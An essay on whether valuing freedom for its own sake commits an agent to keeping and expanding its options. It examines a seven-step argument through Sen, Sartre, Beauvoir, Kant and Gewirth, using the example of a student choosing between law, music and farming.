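# Does valuing freedom as an end commit an agent to preserving and expanding its options?

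## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether freedom of choice is worth having for its own sake or only for what people get by using it. If an agent values its freedom for its own sake, must it also preserve its options and try to gain more? Some philosophers argue that it must, because nobody can consistently care about choosing freely and not care whether there is anything to choose. Others reply that a person can value her freedom and still give up most of her options, since every use of freedom closes some of them. The dispute belongs mainly to ethics and political philosophy, but economists and decision theorists contribute formal methods for comparing sets of options.

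A student can still become a lawyer, a musician or a farmer. She has the grades for law school, she has kept up the cello, and her uncle will take her on at his farm. She says she values her freedom for its own sake. The law school's deadline is Friday, and the application would take a week that she would rather spend practising. Does what she says about freedom commit her to applying? If it does, does it also commit her to looking for a fourth career, such as veterinary medicine, in which she has so far taken no interest?

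### Valuing, options and commitment

To value something as an end, or as a terminal value, is to value it for its own sake and not only for what it brings about. The economist Amartya Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, sorted defenders of freedom by this distinction and found people of very different politics on each side. Milton Friedman defended people's freedom to choose mainly because it is so productive, whereas James Buchanan made a case for liberties that did not rest on their results. Among socialists, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner justified individual freedoms by their effect on the allocation of resources. Marx valued them as ends, and imagined a society in which a person could hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon and criticise after dinner without ever becoming a hunter, a fisherman or a critic.

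The student may want all three careers open only because she does not yet know which will suit her. Economists call this a preference for flexibility, and in this case she values the options as a means. Suppose a reliable adviser convinces her that farming will always suit her best. If uncertainty was her only reason for keeping law and music open, she no longer has one, but she may still have a reason if she also values her freedom as an end.

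An option is a course of action that an agent can take if it chooses to, whether or not it wants to. The agent's option set, which economists call a menu, contains all the options open to it at one time. The student's is {law, music, farming}. Another example is the budget set in consumer theory, which contains every bundle of goods that a person can buy with her income at current prices. Sen points out that standard theory rates a budget set by the bundle the consumer picks, so she would count as equally well off if every other bundle vanished. He calls it a non sequitur to infer, as people sometimes do, that her freedom would also be unchanged, because how much freedom a person has is different from how much good it does her. A student who would have chosen farming anyway still loses an option when the law school turns her down.

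Write S for an agent's option set today and S′ for its option set next year. The agent preserves its options if every member of S is also in S′, and expands them if S′ has a member that S lacks. Neither implies the other. If the student keeps her three career options and adds none, she preserves her options without expanding them. If she qualifies as a vet but gives up the cello, she expands her options without preserving them, and she still has three.

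A commitment is whatever an agent must value or do to be consistent with what it already values. Philosophers call the simplest case instrumental coherence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person is incoherent if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. The fault lies in how her attitudes fit together, and it can arise whether the end is good or bad. A madman who intends to start a nuclear war, and who knows that he must intend to press a button to do it, is coherent if he intends to press the button, but it does not follow that he ought to. Stephen Darwall, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality*, holds that someone who fails to take the means violates a separate requirement of coherence, which by itself has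 no bearing on what reasons a person has. So even if the student's values commit her to applying to law school, she may not have good reason to apply.

A fixed objective is a final goal that the agent neither chose nor can revise by its own deliberation. Aristotle claimed that deliberation is about means, and for an agent of this kind, deliberation can settle only how to pursue its final goal. In *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) describe a human capacity to resolve by reflection what one is to do, and they speak of "deliberative self-determination". The student has that capacity, so she can ask whether freedom deserves the place she gives it and change her mind. An agent with a fixed objective cannot change its final goal this way, though it may reason just as well as she does about how to reach it.

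### Three things called freedom

When the student says "my freedom," she could mean her capacity to set her own ends (freedom to choose), her ability to achieve them (freedom to obtain), or the range of options open to her. A person can have any one of these but not much of another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives an example of someone with a wide range of options but little self-direction. A driver turns left at a fork and right at a crossroads. Nobody blocks any of the roads, but she takes these turnings because she is addicted to cigarettes and wants to reach the tobacconist before it closes, though she knows she will probably miss a train to an appointment she cares about. She has plenty of freedom if freedom is a matter of "how many doors are open", but rather little if it is a matter of controlling her own life. In a 1958 essay,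 Isaiah Berlin called the absence of obstacles negative liberty and self-mastery positive liberty, and much of the later literature starts from his distinction.

Setting an end also differs from achieving it. Sen describes a man who goes hungry because wages are low or because he has no work, though nobody has stopped him from seeking a job or a higher wage. He can aim to eat properly but cannot do it. The economist Frank Knight thought it a misuse of words to call a shortage of money a loss of freedom rather than a loss of power. But he also held that the freedom to perform an act means nothing to someone who lacks the means to perform it. Sen responds that the label matters less than giving the loss its due weight.

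Ability and range are easier to confuse. Suppose the law school rejects the student and an injured hand ends her music, but farming was what she wanted most. She can still achieve her end, even though her set of career options has only one member.

The labels in the literature do not match these distinctions one for one. Michael Garnett, in *Unity and Disunity in the Positive Tradition*, finds writers using "positive freedom" for options that a person can actually exercise, collective self-determination, psychological self-government and self-realisation. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, uses "opportunity freedom" to mean the extent to which a set of options gives a decision maker real opportunities to achieve. This combines range with ability and leaves aside how the person acquired her ends.

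### The argument in seven steps

The case for saying that the student must keep her options, and add to them, runs as follows.

1. The agent values its freedom of choice as an end.
2. Freedom of choice requires goals that the agent can attain.
3. Whoever wills an end is committed to the necessary means.
4. So the agent is committed to preserving the means to attainable goals.
5. Each added option adds freedom.
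6. To value something as an end is to promote it.
7. So the agent is committed to expanding its options.

Step (1) is what the student says about herself, although Sartre, according to the magazine Philosophy Now, thought that consistency demands it of everyone. Step (2) ties the capacity to set ends to the ability to achieve them. On this view, a student who could decide on any career but enter none would lack freedom of choice in the sense she cares about. An attainable goal is one she could reach with means within her power. Step (3) is the means-end principle, which philosophers usually trace to Kant. It allows an agent to give up the end instead of taking the means. Together these steps yield (4).

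Step (5) is a claim about how much freedom an agent has, and a person could accept it while thinking some of the added freedom worthless. Garnett, following Ian Carter, distinguishes the value of a liberty as the liberty to do some particular thing from its value simply as liberty, which Carter calls non-specific value. The student who sees no point in being able to become a vet can still ask whether that option has non-specific value. Step (6) is a claim about what it means to value something. To promote a thing is to bring about more of it where one can, so if each option adds freedom and valuing freedom means promoting it, (7) follows.

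The inference to (7) does not use (2) or (4). The two halves of the argument share the student's avowal in (1), and "freedom" must keep the same meaning from there to each conclusion. If she means her capacity to set her own ends, she has not yet said anything about how many careers there should be, which is the subject of (5).

### Keeping options without adding to them

An agent can be bound by (4) but not by (7). Suppose freedom of choice requires at least two careers that the student could really enter, and any careers beyond the second make no difference to it. Let F(S) be the freedom that an option set S gives her, where F(S) = 1 if S has two or more members and 0 otherwise. Her present set scores 1. Adding veterinary medicine leaves the score at 1, so (5) is false and nothing commits her to adding a fourth career. But if she lets her options shrink to farming alone, the score drops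 to 0. She is therefore committed to keeping the means to at least two careers, as (4) requires.

The same gap appears if (5) is true and (6) is false. Suppose that every career adds freedom, but that valuing freedom as an end requires the student only not to damage the freedom she has. People sometimes value things in this way. Someone who cares about keeping her promises for its own sake does not make extra promises just to increase the number kept. The student must then protect the means to her attainable goals, but she may ignore the vet school's prospectus. Each supposition is consistent with steps (1) to (4), so (7) needs support that those steps do not give, even if neither supposition is correct.

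On its own, (4) requires less of the student than it may seem to, because (3) covers only necessary means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying is one way to get there. She is not obviously incoherent if she refuses to fly, because she may think going by sea is cheaper and intend to do that. Law school is in roughly the same position, as one way for the student to have a goal she can attain. While the cello and the farm remain, she can let Friday pass without contradicting herself. If freedom requires two attainable careers, law becomes necessary only when she has lost one of the others. To conclude that she must keep all three, we have to add that each lost option takes away some freedom, which is (5) in reverse.

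It also matters when the agent must act. A first-year doctoral student who intends to earn her degree knows that she will have to submit final paperwork, but it isn't clear that she is incoherent if she doesn't yet intend to submit it, since she may trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. Likewise, if the uncle's offer stands for ten years, the student need not do anything about farming this week. A commitment to preserve options is most urgent for the options with the earliest deadlines, whatever their other merits.

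Promoting freedom can conflict with preserving options. If each career adds the same amount of freedom and the student must bring about as much freedom as she can, she should give up farming whenever doing so would gain her two new careers. An agent that accepts (5) and (6) has a reason to avoid losing options only if the loss would not bring a larger gain in freedom.

### Meeting a commitment by dropping the end

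Philosophers read the means-end principle in two ways. On the narrow reading, if a person intends an end and believes that she must intend a certain means to achieve it, coherence requires her to intend the means. This has a troubling implication if requirements of coherence also settle what people ought to do. A ruler who intends to stay in power, and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival, ought then to intend the killing. John Broome and R. Jay Wallace, among others, prefer a wide reading, on which the requirement applies to the combination of attitudes. The ruler can satisfy it by intending the means, giving up the end, or abandoning his belief that the means is necessary. Critics object, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, that this treats the three responses alike.

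Suppose the cello and the farm are no longer options, so the student's freedom really does depend on law school. She can apply by Friday. She can discover that the school takes late applicants, in which case she was wrong to believe that applying by Friday was necessary. Or she can stop valuing her freedom as an end.

That last course differs from losing interest in law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a perfectly contented slave, who wants nothing that she is prevented from having. If freedom were the absence of obstacles to what one wants, she would be free, and anyone could become freer by wanting less. Some theorists of positive freedom, John Macmurray among them, accept this. Berlin compared wanting less in order to be freer to getting rid of a wound by cutting off the leg. Defenders of negative liberty avoid the result by saying that a free person is one whom nobody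 prevents from doing whatever she *might* want to do. On their view, the student's indifference to law changes neither her option set nor (4), because the end at issue is her freedom and not a legal career. She escapes the commitment only by withdrawing (1).

A person who values freedom as an end can stop valuing it. The argument sets out what goes with valuing freedom, but nothing in it requires her to continue. An agent whose fixed objective was its own freedom could not stop. It would have to take the means to that freedom, or find that it had been wrong about what they were.

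## Sartre and Beauvoir on willing freedom for its own sake

A person who stops valuing her freedom as an end escapes whatever that value committed her to. In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre (1946) argued that nobody can do this honestly, because anyone who understands where values come from will see that she must will freedom as their foundation. If he was right, every clear-headed chooser would have to accept step (1), not just the student who happens to say it about herself.

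### Values that depend on the chooser

Sartre starts with the example of a paper-knife. The craftsman who makes one already knows what it is for, so the knife has a purpose before it exists. If God had made people to a plan, they would have a purpose in the same way. Sartre was an atheist, and he concluded that a person first exists and then defines herself by what she does. She has no ready-made list of values to consult. During the war, a pupil whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940 asked Sartre for advice. He wanted to join the Free French Forces in England, but his mother lived only for him. Christian charity did not settle whom he should love more. Kant's rule against treating people as means did not help either, since he risked treating his mother that way if he left and the fighters that way if he stayed. Sartre told him that he was free and should choose.

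His critics objected that in that case nobody could criticise anyone else's choice. Sartre's argument about freedom is part of his reply, and it runs roughly like this:

(a) Nothing has value until someone chooses to value it.

(b) So whatever a person values owes its value to her own free choice.

(c) A person who wills a value and also claims that it imposed itself on her is deceiving herself.

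(d) So a person who does not deceive herself wills her freedom as the foundation of everything else she values.

Sartre uses the paper-knife to support (a). He directs step (c) at people who plead that their passions or duties left them no choice. He calls their position an error of fact first and a moral fault only afterwards, and says "strict consistency" alone is good faith. He then moves very quickly to (d). He adds that nobody wills freedom in the abstract. Someone who joins a revolutionary society wills certain concrete ends, and wills freedom in willing them.

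The student cannot work out from (d) which career to choose or how many to keep open. Sartre compares two heroines from novels. Maggie Tulliver, in *The Mill on the Floss*, gives up the man she loves because he is engaged to someone else. La Sanseverina, in Stendhal's *The Charterhouse of Parma*, would in Maggie's place have taken him and let the fiancée suffer. Sartre considers the two moralities equivalent because both women have freedom as their overriding aim. Although Maggie closes off the option she most wants, he does not think she cares any less about freedom.

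Sartre also criticizes people who take comfort in abilities they never used, telling themselves that only circumstances have held them back. He replies that a person is the sum of what she does, and he sees no reason to credit Racine with the capacity to write a tragedy that Racine did not write. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that options have non-specific value, meaning value simply as options. If the student kept law, music and farming open for twenty years and entered none of them, she would on Sartre's account have made very little of herself.

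### Does consistency make freedom valuable?

In *Is an Existentialist Ethics Possible?*, Crowe reports the usual objection that Sartre draws a conclusion about value from a description. If (a), (b) and (c) are all true, they explain where values come from, but someone can accept that explanation without valuing the source. A gardener who knows that her roses depend on manure may want a great deal of it without valuing it for its own sake. Similarly, Sartre's argument at most gives a person reason to value her freedom as a condition of having values at all, whereas (1) is the claim that she values it as an end.

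Crowe thinks the objection misreads Sartre. On his interpretation, Sartre was pointing out that freedom's value is self-evident to anyone who examines her moral beliefs, not trying to prove it, so that acting against freedom is inconsistent with something she already accepts. Crowe argues that people often face several goods that no single principle can rank, as the pupil discovered, and then they can only choose. So nobody can reflect on moral questions without noticing how central choice is. That may well be true, but, as with the gardener, a thing can be central to an activity and matter only for the sake of that activity. Crowe also admits that disputes about self-evident values tend to break down into claim and counter-claim.

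Anderson (2013), in *Sartre's Second or Dialectical Ethics*, repairs the argument by adding a premise. He agrees that it is rational to value the source of all one's values, but only for someone who has already chosen to value logical consistency and consistency with the facts. On Sartre's early view, nothing, including consistency, has value until someone chooses it, so Sartre cannot require anyone to value consistency without begging the question. The more modest conclusion is that a person must value freedom *if* she values consistency. The gardener can still answer this argument, because she can be perfectly consistent and want manure only for the roses.

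Simone de Beauvoir, Sartre's close intellectual ally, tried in *The Ethics of Ambiguity* (1947) to supply the ethics that his philosophy seemed to lack. Her condition differs from Anderson's: whoever seeks to justify her life must want freedom absolutely and above everything else. Beauvoir admits that nothing forces a person to seek this justification, just as a religious believer is free to sin and is bound by divine law only once he has decided to save his soul. Her condition gives a stronger reason to want freedom than Anderson's does. A person who wants a life she can stand behind, and who believes that no outside authority can vouch for it, has only her own free choosing to rely on, though she can still give up wanting such a life.

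Sartre later stopped treating freedom as the highest goal. Anderson describes 165 pages of handwritten notes for a lecture Sartre gave in Rome in 1964, in which Sartre makes human need the source of values. People do not choose to need oxygen, knowledge or love, so they do not decide whether these things have value for them. The ultimate goal becomes satisfying human needs, and freedom is one need among many. Anderson had found the earlier goal obscure. He writes that it is clear enough what it means to remove obstacles to freedom, but he asks what the liberated freedom is for if it is only for more freedom. On the later view, human beings have something close to a fixed objective, since they did not choose their final goal and cannot replace it by thinking.

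Consistency alone, then, does not oblige anyone to accept (1). The student accepts it anyway, but she needs to know what willing her freedom would require her to do. Sartre's earlier philosophy makes this question difficult.

### The freedom of a prisoner

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Sartre claimed that human freedom is absolute and that a slave in chains is as free as his master. If so, the student loses no freedom by missing the law school's deadline and gains none by learning to treat horses. She could value her freedom above everything and still have no reason to care how many options she has.

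Sartre distinguished freedom to choose from freedom to obtain and called only the first absolute, as Landau explains in *Sartre's Absolute Freedom in Being and Nothingness*. The ends a person is free to choose are her fundamental projects, which also determine what her situation means to her. In Sartre's example, a mountain is a challenge or an obstacle to someone who takes up climbing, but neither to a lawyer. The climber may fail to reach the top. Landau adds a property developer, who may fail to build hotels on the slopes, and an environmental activist, who may fail to save the habitat. All three would then lack some freedom to obtain. But each could fail in that way only because of a project she had chosen, and Sartre concludes that the failure leaves her freedom to choose intact.

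Everyday decisions mostly fall under freedom to obtain. A man with a flat tyre realises he won't reach his client in time, so he decides to sign with another client or drop the deal. Sartre treats this as a decision about means. Similarly, if the student has settled on law, her choice between two law schools is about how to obtain what she wants. Her choice between law and music could count as an exercise of freedom to choose if it decides what she will live for.

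Sartre says that a prisoner is always free to *try* to escape. He thinks it would be absurd to claim that the prisoner is always free to walk out, and trivial to claim that he is always free to long for release. For Sartre, choosing has to include some beginning of action, because otherwise nobody could tell a choice from a daydream.

Landau argues that if choosing means starting to act, as Sartre requires, a person's circumstances limit what she can choose as well as what she can obtain. He imagines a slave in an Alabama quarry in 1840. The man can decide to be inwardly submissive or resentful, but he cannot take up the project of becoming a governor, a botanist, or a violinist, as his master can. If he has never heard of botany, he cannot even wish to be a botanist. Under torture, almost anyone has only one project, which is to make the pain stop, and the pain has imposed it. Sartre had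 a reply to cases like these. He said that clouds make someone cancel an outing only because of a deeper project, ultimately her whole relation to the world, which the weather does not change. Landau answers that experience can change even that relation, making a person more trusting or more apprehensive.

Sartre's defenders have tried to justify the word "absolute". David Detmer, as Landau reports, takes it to mean that no situation can completely determine how a person interprets it, what project she forms or how she acts on it. Landau calls this a stronger theory than Sartre's, but he does not believe Sartre held it. A person whom no situation *completely* determines is partly free, and "absolutely" is an odd word for that. Detmer's proposal does look strained as a reading of the book, but it is easier to believe than Sartre's original view. It also removes the student's difficulty, because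 if freedom to choose can be partial, she can have more or less of it.

Landau adds that if Diane can choose among a hundred projects and Bob between two, Diane is freer to choose. This amounts to step (5) for freedom to choose, though his example compares very unequal ranges and doesn't show that a hundred-and-first project would make Diane freer. He also says that a project with no chance of success is a dream or a fantasy, which would support step (2), the claim that freedom of choice requires attainable goals. This is too strong. A prisoner who tunnels towards bedrock without knowing it is there has no chance of getting out, but he has started to dig, so by Sartre's definition he has chosen. To adopt a project, a person seems to need only to believe that she might succeed. If so, the student's freedom to choose shrinks when she *learns* that she can't get into law school, which may be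 months after the last place has gone.

### The stone wall and the closed door

Beauvoir asks, as an objection to her own view, what it could mean to will oneself free if people are free to begin with. She answers that freedom is not a possession that a person either has or lacks.

Beauvoir thinks everyone has natural freedom, the spontaneity with which people throw themselves into things. She compares it to the swerve of the atoms in Epicurus's physics, which could happen at any moment and in any direction. An atom had to end up somewhere, but where it ended up didn't justify its movement. Willed freedom, or moral freedom, begins when a person takes up a project as her own and commits to it. Beauvoir argues that nobody can deliberately will herself unfree, because deciding is already a use of freedom. But a person can neglect to will herself free, out of laziness, heedlessness, caprice,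 cowardice or impatience. If the student drifts into farming because her uncle happened to ring first, she has as much natural freedom as anyone, but she has not willed herself free.

De Beauvoir also says that willing an end means committing to keep willing it, and that a person shows this commitment through patience, courage and fidelity. Someone who wants one thing today and another tomorrow is still swerving like the atom. Such a commitment already counts against keeping every option open. If the student is faithful to the cello, she will spend the week practising instead of applying to law school.

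Projects eventually meet obstacles, some of which cannot be removed. De Beauvoir first considers responding with stubbornness. A man who keeps beating his fist against a stone wall uses up his freedom in a useless gesture. Resignation is hardly better. A young man hopes for a happy or glorious life, fails to get it, and in middle age looks back on those hopes with indifference, as if they had belonged to someone else. The Stoics made a policy of such indifference. If a door won't open, I can agree not to open it, and then nothing stands in my way. De Beauvoir replies that this saves only "an abstract notion of freedom", since my power has no limits only because I have stopped trying to do anything with it. She says nobody would call it a triumph of freedom when people are so afraid of defeat that they never attempt anything.

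De Beauvoir's example of the door is her argument for step (2). A person who gave up every end that met resistance would keep her natural freedom whole but have no project to use it in. This may not contradict her claim to value freedom. A student who valued only her bare capacity to set ends could accept the closed door and lose nothing she cared about. De Beauvoir objects that a capacity with no project to use it in isn't what people care about when they care about freedom. Most people would probably agree, but this is an appeal to their judgment, not a proof.

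### Van Gogh and the indefinite movement

De Beauvoir thinks a project should have a particular content, such as painting, and that through this content a person should also aim to keep exercising her freedom. This aim lets her respond to an obstacle without struggling against it uselessly or resigning herself to it. Van Gogh, in De Beauvoir's telling, calmly accepted when he was ill that he might never paint again. She does not count this as resignation, because painting had been his way of living and communicating with others, and he could continue that in another form even in an asylum. She says that a person lives through such a loss in heartbreak, because the project loses its particular content, but also with joy, because he is free to begin something new.

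The man at the door and Van Gogh both give up something they cannot have, but the man at the door stops wanting it, while Van Gogh continues to pursue what he had wanted painting for. So a person can lose the option that matters most to her and keep her freedom, provided that she has something to go on to and can revise her ends. If painting had been Van Gogh's fixed objective, he could have looked for other ways to paint, but he could not have replaced painting with anything else.

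De Beauvoir concludes that a freedom cannot will itself "without willing itself as an indefinite movement", meaning one with no set stopping point. The book gives two reasons. First, a finished act becomes a mere fact about a person's past unless she takes it up again in something further, as artists build on earlier works to make new ones possible. Second, if she stakes her freedom entirely on a single goal, whatever blocks that goal also stops her freedom. She protects herself against this by aiming at further choosing as well. So a person who wills freedom also wills that there be a next project. This requires more than keeping her present options, since she could keep them all and never begin anything.

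De Beauvoir says Van Gogh's kind of recovery is possible only if a person keeps some control over his future and his situation opens up more possibilities to him. She thinks no punishment is more hateful than forced work without a point, as when soldiers march up and down or a prisoner digs a ditch, fills it in and digs it again. In September 1946, revolts broke out in Italy after the authorities put unemployed people to work breaking useless pebbles. She considers life imprisonment the most horrible punishment because it keeps a person alive but denies her any way to give her life a meaning. A soldier on punishment drill can still choose to march smartly, drag his feet or sing under his breath. But none of these options opens up further possibilities for him, and counting them would not show this.

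The prisoner and his jailer thus have the same natural freedom, but the jailer is in a better situation to will it. Miyasaki, in *Simone de Beauvoir's Ambiguously Marxist Critique of Consequentialism*, places *The Ethics of Ambiguity* at a turning point in Beauvoir's thought. In the mid-1940s she still agreed with Sartre that people respond freely to any circumstances, though she had begun to insist that their concrete possibilities differ. Miyasaki argues that in *The Ethics of Ambiguity* a person's ability to act on her chosen projects comes to matter more ethically than whether she chose them with complete freedom. In a 1963 memoir, Beauvoir wrote that this book irritated her more than any of her others, and she criticised her writings of the period as idealist. She had come to think that material circumstances deserved even more weight than she had given them.

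### The open future

In the third part of the book, which deals with other people, de Beauvoir defines oppression as a situation in which a person's efforts fall back uselessly because someone has cut them off from their goals. She holds that only people can oppress. An explorer who has to turn back or a scientist baffled by a phenomenon meets resistance, which she thinks supports action as the air supports a dove in flight. Oppressors keep others below the level that humanity has already reached and use their labour to move ahead themselves. She describes workers who repeat mechanical gestures all day and have just enough leisure to recover their strength. Such a worker may preserve the same options from week to week, but a life that only maintains itself is, in her words, "only not dying". He lacks an open future, in which he could go beyond his present situation through his own projects.

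De Beauvoir explicitly distinguishes having an open future from being able to do whatever one likes. On her view, I am oppressed if someone throws me into prison, but not if someone stops me from throwing my neighbour into prison. Slaveholders in the American South complained that the abolitionists were taking away their freedom, and by a simple count of options they were right, since a planter who may no longer own slaves has one fewer option. De Beauvoir answers that respecting other people's freedom does not limit one's own. If she is right, step (5) is false in its general form, because options to close off other people's futures add nothing to a person's freedom, and losing them does not reduce it.

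Sartre and de Beauvoir both hold that anyone who wills her own freedom must will everyone's. Sartre asserts this in his lecture, remarking that each person's freedom depends on that of others, but does little to prove it. *Freedom, Existentialism, and Innocent Victims*, a summary of a paper that Anderson published in 1976, sets out a fuller argument drawn from de Beauvoir. A person depends on free human beings to give her life meaning or justification, and she wants this recognition from equals who can truly appreciate her life. Consistency therefore requires her to value other people's freedom and to help them become her equals. This argument works for people who want such recognition, but a contented recluse could reject it from the start. De Beauvoir also argues that other people shape the future and so largely determine which projects will be possible in it, which applies even to the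 recluse.

De Beauvoir also wants new possibilities, and she comes nearest to step (7) when she writes about science and technology. She thinks science goes wrong when it hopes to possess the truth once and for all, and that each discovery should aim to make further discoveries possible. Technology looks absurd to her if its purpose is to save time, because time cannot be stored, and she doubts that aeroplanes, telephones and radio have made people happier. She thinks technology makes sense as "the opening of ever new possibilities for man". She also says that people tend to increase their power and not to reduce themselves. But she does not rely on steps (5) and (6). She never says that each added option contributes its own amount of freedom, or that valuing freedom means bringing about as much of it as one can. She holds that existence "exists only by being spent", so a new possibility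 matters because someone can take it up. On this view, an invention that widened everyone's choices but that nobody ever used would seem to have little point.

### Projects and option sets

The student could spend the next ten years keeping law, music and farming open as careers, and qualify as a vet as well, without starting work in any of the four. She would have preserved and expanded her options. Or she could join an orchestra, let law and farming go, and find after some years that she can also compose and teach. She would have lost two of her original options and gained two that she had never considered. De Beauvoir's account favours the orchestra, but it would not favour a post that bound her to play the same four pieces every night until she retired, because that project would leave her without an open future.

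For de Beauvoir, then, a person who wills her freedom must ensure that she can still go on to something when her present project ends or fails. This requirement is a version of step (4), but it protects no particular option, as Van Gogh's example shows. The person also has reason to prefer projects that can lead to further ones, and to welcome discoveries that make new ones possible. De Beauvoir supports step (7) only to that extent. Her view does not oblige the student to investigate veterinary medicine if music already leads to further projects.

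De Beauvoir also warns against living for the next possibility. She says that people must regard their undertakings as finite and will them absolutely, and she compares someone who pursues the future without end to a madman running after his shadow. This warning mostly concerns a future beyond anyone's control. A person who works for a revolution that will come after her death cannot rely on what people will do with it, so the work has to have its meaning for her now. Within a single life, the warning is compatible with de Beauvoir's earlier demand that every goal be the starting point of a new one. The student can care about tonight's concert for itself and still be glad that there is a tour in the spring.

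De Beauvoir allows for a freely chosen death, which is the clearest evidence that she is not asking for the largest option set. She writes that in some extreme situations the future is entirely closed, and a person can then complete her revolt only by refusing the situation altogether, in suicide. An agent committed to having as many options as possible could never accept suicide while it had any option left, however trivial. De Beauvoir demands an open future, but her demand no longer applies when no such future is within reach, just as the means-end principle covers only means within the agent's power.

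De Beauvoir does not extend this to every wish to die. In the third part of the book she describes a young woman who tries to kill herself after a disappointment in love. Her friends find her and call a doctor, and she later has a family and is happy. De Beauvoir says the friends were right to step in because they enabled her to reconsider freely what she had done in haste. Using force on someone in despair is justified only if it opens real possibilities to that person, and whoever uses it owes her help in finding means and reasons to live. The young woman presumably also believed that she had nothing ahead of her. She was mistaken, and anyone in despair who believes this may be mistaken too.

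## Kant and Gewirth on the means to whatever ends one may set

De Beauvoir thought that a person who wills her freedom must be able to go on to another project when her present one ends, but people rarely know what the next one will be. The student may tire of music at thirty and take up a pursuit she hasn't heard of today. Step (4) commits her to preserving the means to attainable goals, and it is hard to see how this could cover a goal she has not set. Immanuel Kant and, two centuries later, the American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that a rational agent must want certain means anyway, because they serve whatever ends it may come to have.

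### Willing the means

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), held that a person who wills an end also wills the necessary means within his power, if reason governs what he does. He thought this followed from what willing is. To will something, rather than wish for it, is to think of oneself as bringing it about, which already involves using means. His example is dividing a line into two equal parts. A person has to learn from geometry that this requires drawing two arcs from the endpoints. But if he knows this and fully wills to divide the line, he doesn't need to learn anything else to will drawing the arcs.

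The principle covers only means within a person's control, so it may commit the student to applying to the law school but cannot commit her to receiving an offer. It also applies to bad ends. Kant puts the physician's instructions for curing a patient on the same level as the poisoner's instructions for killing him, since each serves its purpose perfectly.

Kant adds that we can always be rid of such a precept by giving up the aim. This fits the wide reading of the principle that John Broome prefers. Happiness is one aim that Kant thinks nobody can give up, because all human beings want it by natural necessity. Yet the principle requires almost nothing definite of them, because nobody can work out exactly what will make her happy. Wealth may bring worry and envy, knowledge may only make her more aware of evils she can't avoid, and a long life may be a long misery. Kant concludes that precepts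 of prudence, such as to be frugal and polite, are advice and not strictly commands. The student could be in the same position with her freedom. If she has only a vague idea of what it consists in, she may be unable to name any means she must take to it, however firmly she is committed to it.

### Kant on neglected talents

Kant observes that parents have their children learn many things because nobody knows which ends the children will have later. He complains that parents care so much about this broad training that they neglect to teach children to judge which ends are worth having. The parents' reasoning shows a preference for flexibility that depends on uncertainty, so a parent who knew that her daughter would become a farmer could sensibly leave out Latin.

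Kant makes a stronger claim about a man who has a useful talent but lives comfortably and would rather enjoy himself than develop it. Kant asks whether the man could will that everyone live by the same rule. He admits that a world of such people could exist, and offers the South Sea Islanders, without evidence, as people who neglect their talents. But he says no rational being could *will* such a world, because a rational being necessarily wills the development of all his abilities, which are useful to him for all sorts of possible purposes.

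The means-end principle does not yield this conclusion. The comfortable man wills pleasure, so the principle commits him to the means to pleasure. His talent would serve purposes he doesn't have and may never have. He may lose his money and need a trade, but that depends on luck, not on his being rational. In the second edition, of 1786, Kant wrote that a person's abilities are useful for these purposes and also "given" to him for them. This adds a reason only for someone who believes that nature gave him his abilities for a purpose. In the notes to his translation, Allen Wood denies that Kant's test can produce any positive duty to develop talents. He thinks that asking whether everyone could live by a rule can only disqualify certain rules.

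Kant gave a better argument twelve years later in the *Metaphysics of Morals*. There he wrote that the capacity to set oneself an end, any end whatsoever, distinguishes humanity from animality. Since he had already argued that humanity is an end in itself, he concluded that each person has a duty to cultivate her powers so that they are fit for all sorts of ends, including ones she cannot yet foresee. The earlier argument about the comfortable man did not appeal to the worth of being able to set purposes at all. Here that worth gives him a reason to develop his talent, whatever purposes he has or is likely to have.

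Kant's argument thus moves from the freedom to choose to the freedom to obtain, as step (2) does. The second doesn't automatically follow from the first, because a person could honour her capacity to set ends and do nothing to increase her power to achieve them. Kant acknowledges this in the *Groundwork*, where he allows that neglecting one's talents may be compatible with preserving humanity as an end, though not with furthering it. Step (6) depends on whether valuing something requires a person to further it.

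### How much latitude the duty leaves

Kant calls the duty to develop one's talents a wide duty, which requires a person to adopt a policy but lets her decide much of how to carry it out. A narrow duty, such as the duty not to make lying promises, settles what she must do or avoid on each occasion. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he writes that no principle of reason settles how far she should go in cultivating her abilities. Which abilities she should put first depends on what sort of life she would like to lead and whether she has the powers for it. Kant gives the example of choosing between a trade, commerce and a learned profession.

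Kant could hardly have required an agent to develop *all* her abilities, because they compete for the same hours. If the student spends a week on her application, she loses a week of cello practice, and ten years of serious practice would leave her unskilled at farming. She would violate Kant's duty if she resolved to neglect all her talents, but not if she chose the cello and let Friday's deadline pass. The latitude Kant allows does not extend to skipping the duty whenever she feels lazy, but one duty may limit how far she pursues another, as when she interrupts her studies to care for a sick parent.

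The duty also differs from step (4) in that it protects powers in the person herself, such as memory, skill and bodily strength. If the law school closed, the student would lose an option without losing any power, and Kant's duty would give her no reason to mind. The duty also doesn't depend on her caring about freedom. It binds even the comfortable man, who cares only for pleasure, and neither he nor the student can escape it by giving up an end. But because the duty holds whatever a person values, it does not show what she takes on by valuing her freedom. Showing that requires an argument that starts from what the agent already values.

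### Gewirth's necessary goods

Gewirth set out such an argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He wanted to derive a moral principle from commitments every agent has simply because it acts. Only the first stage matters here, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains it in detail.

An agent acts by its own unforced choice for some purpose, which it must regard as good, at least in the sense of worth achieving by whatever standard it uses. In this sense, a burglar regards his burglary as good, and a hedonist regards his eating and drinking as good even though he knows he overdoes them. A mountain climber, a dissertation writer, a chess student and a tomato grower need very different things. But none of them is likely to achieve anything without both control over her own behaviour, which Gewirth calls freedom, and certain general abilities and resources,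 which he calls well-being. Since every agent wants to succeed, every agent must regard its own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.

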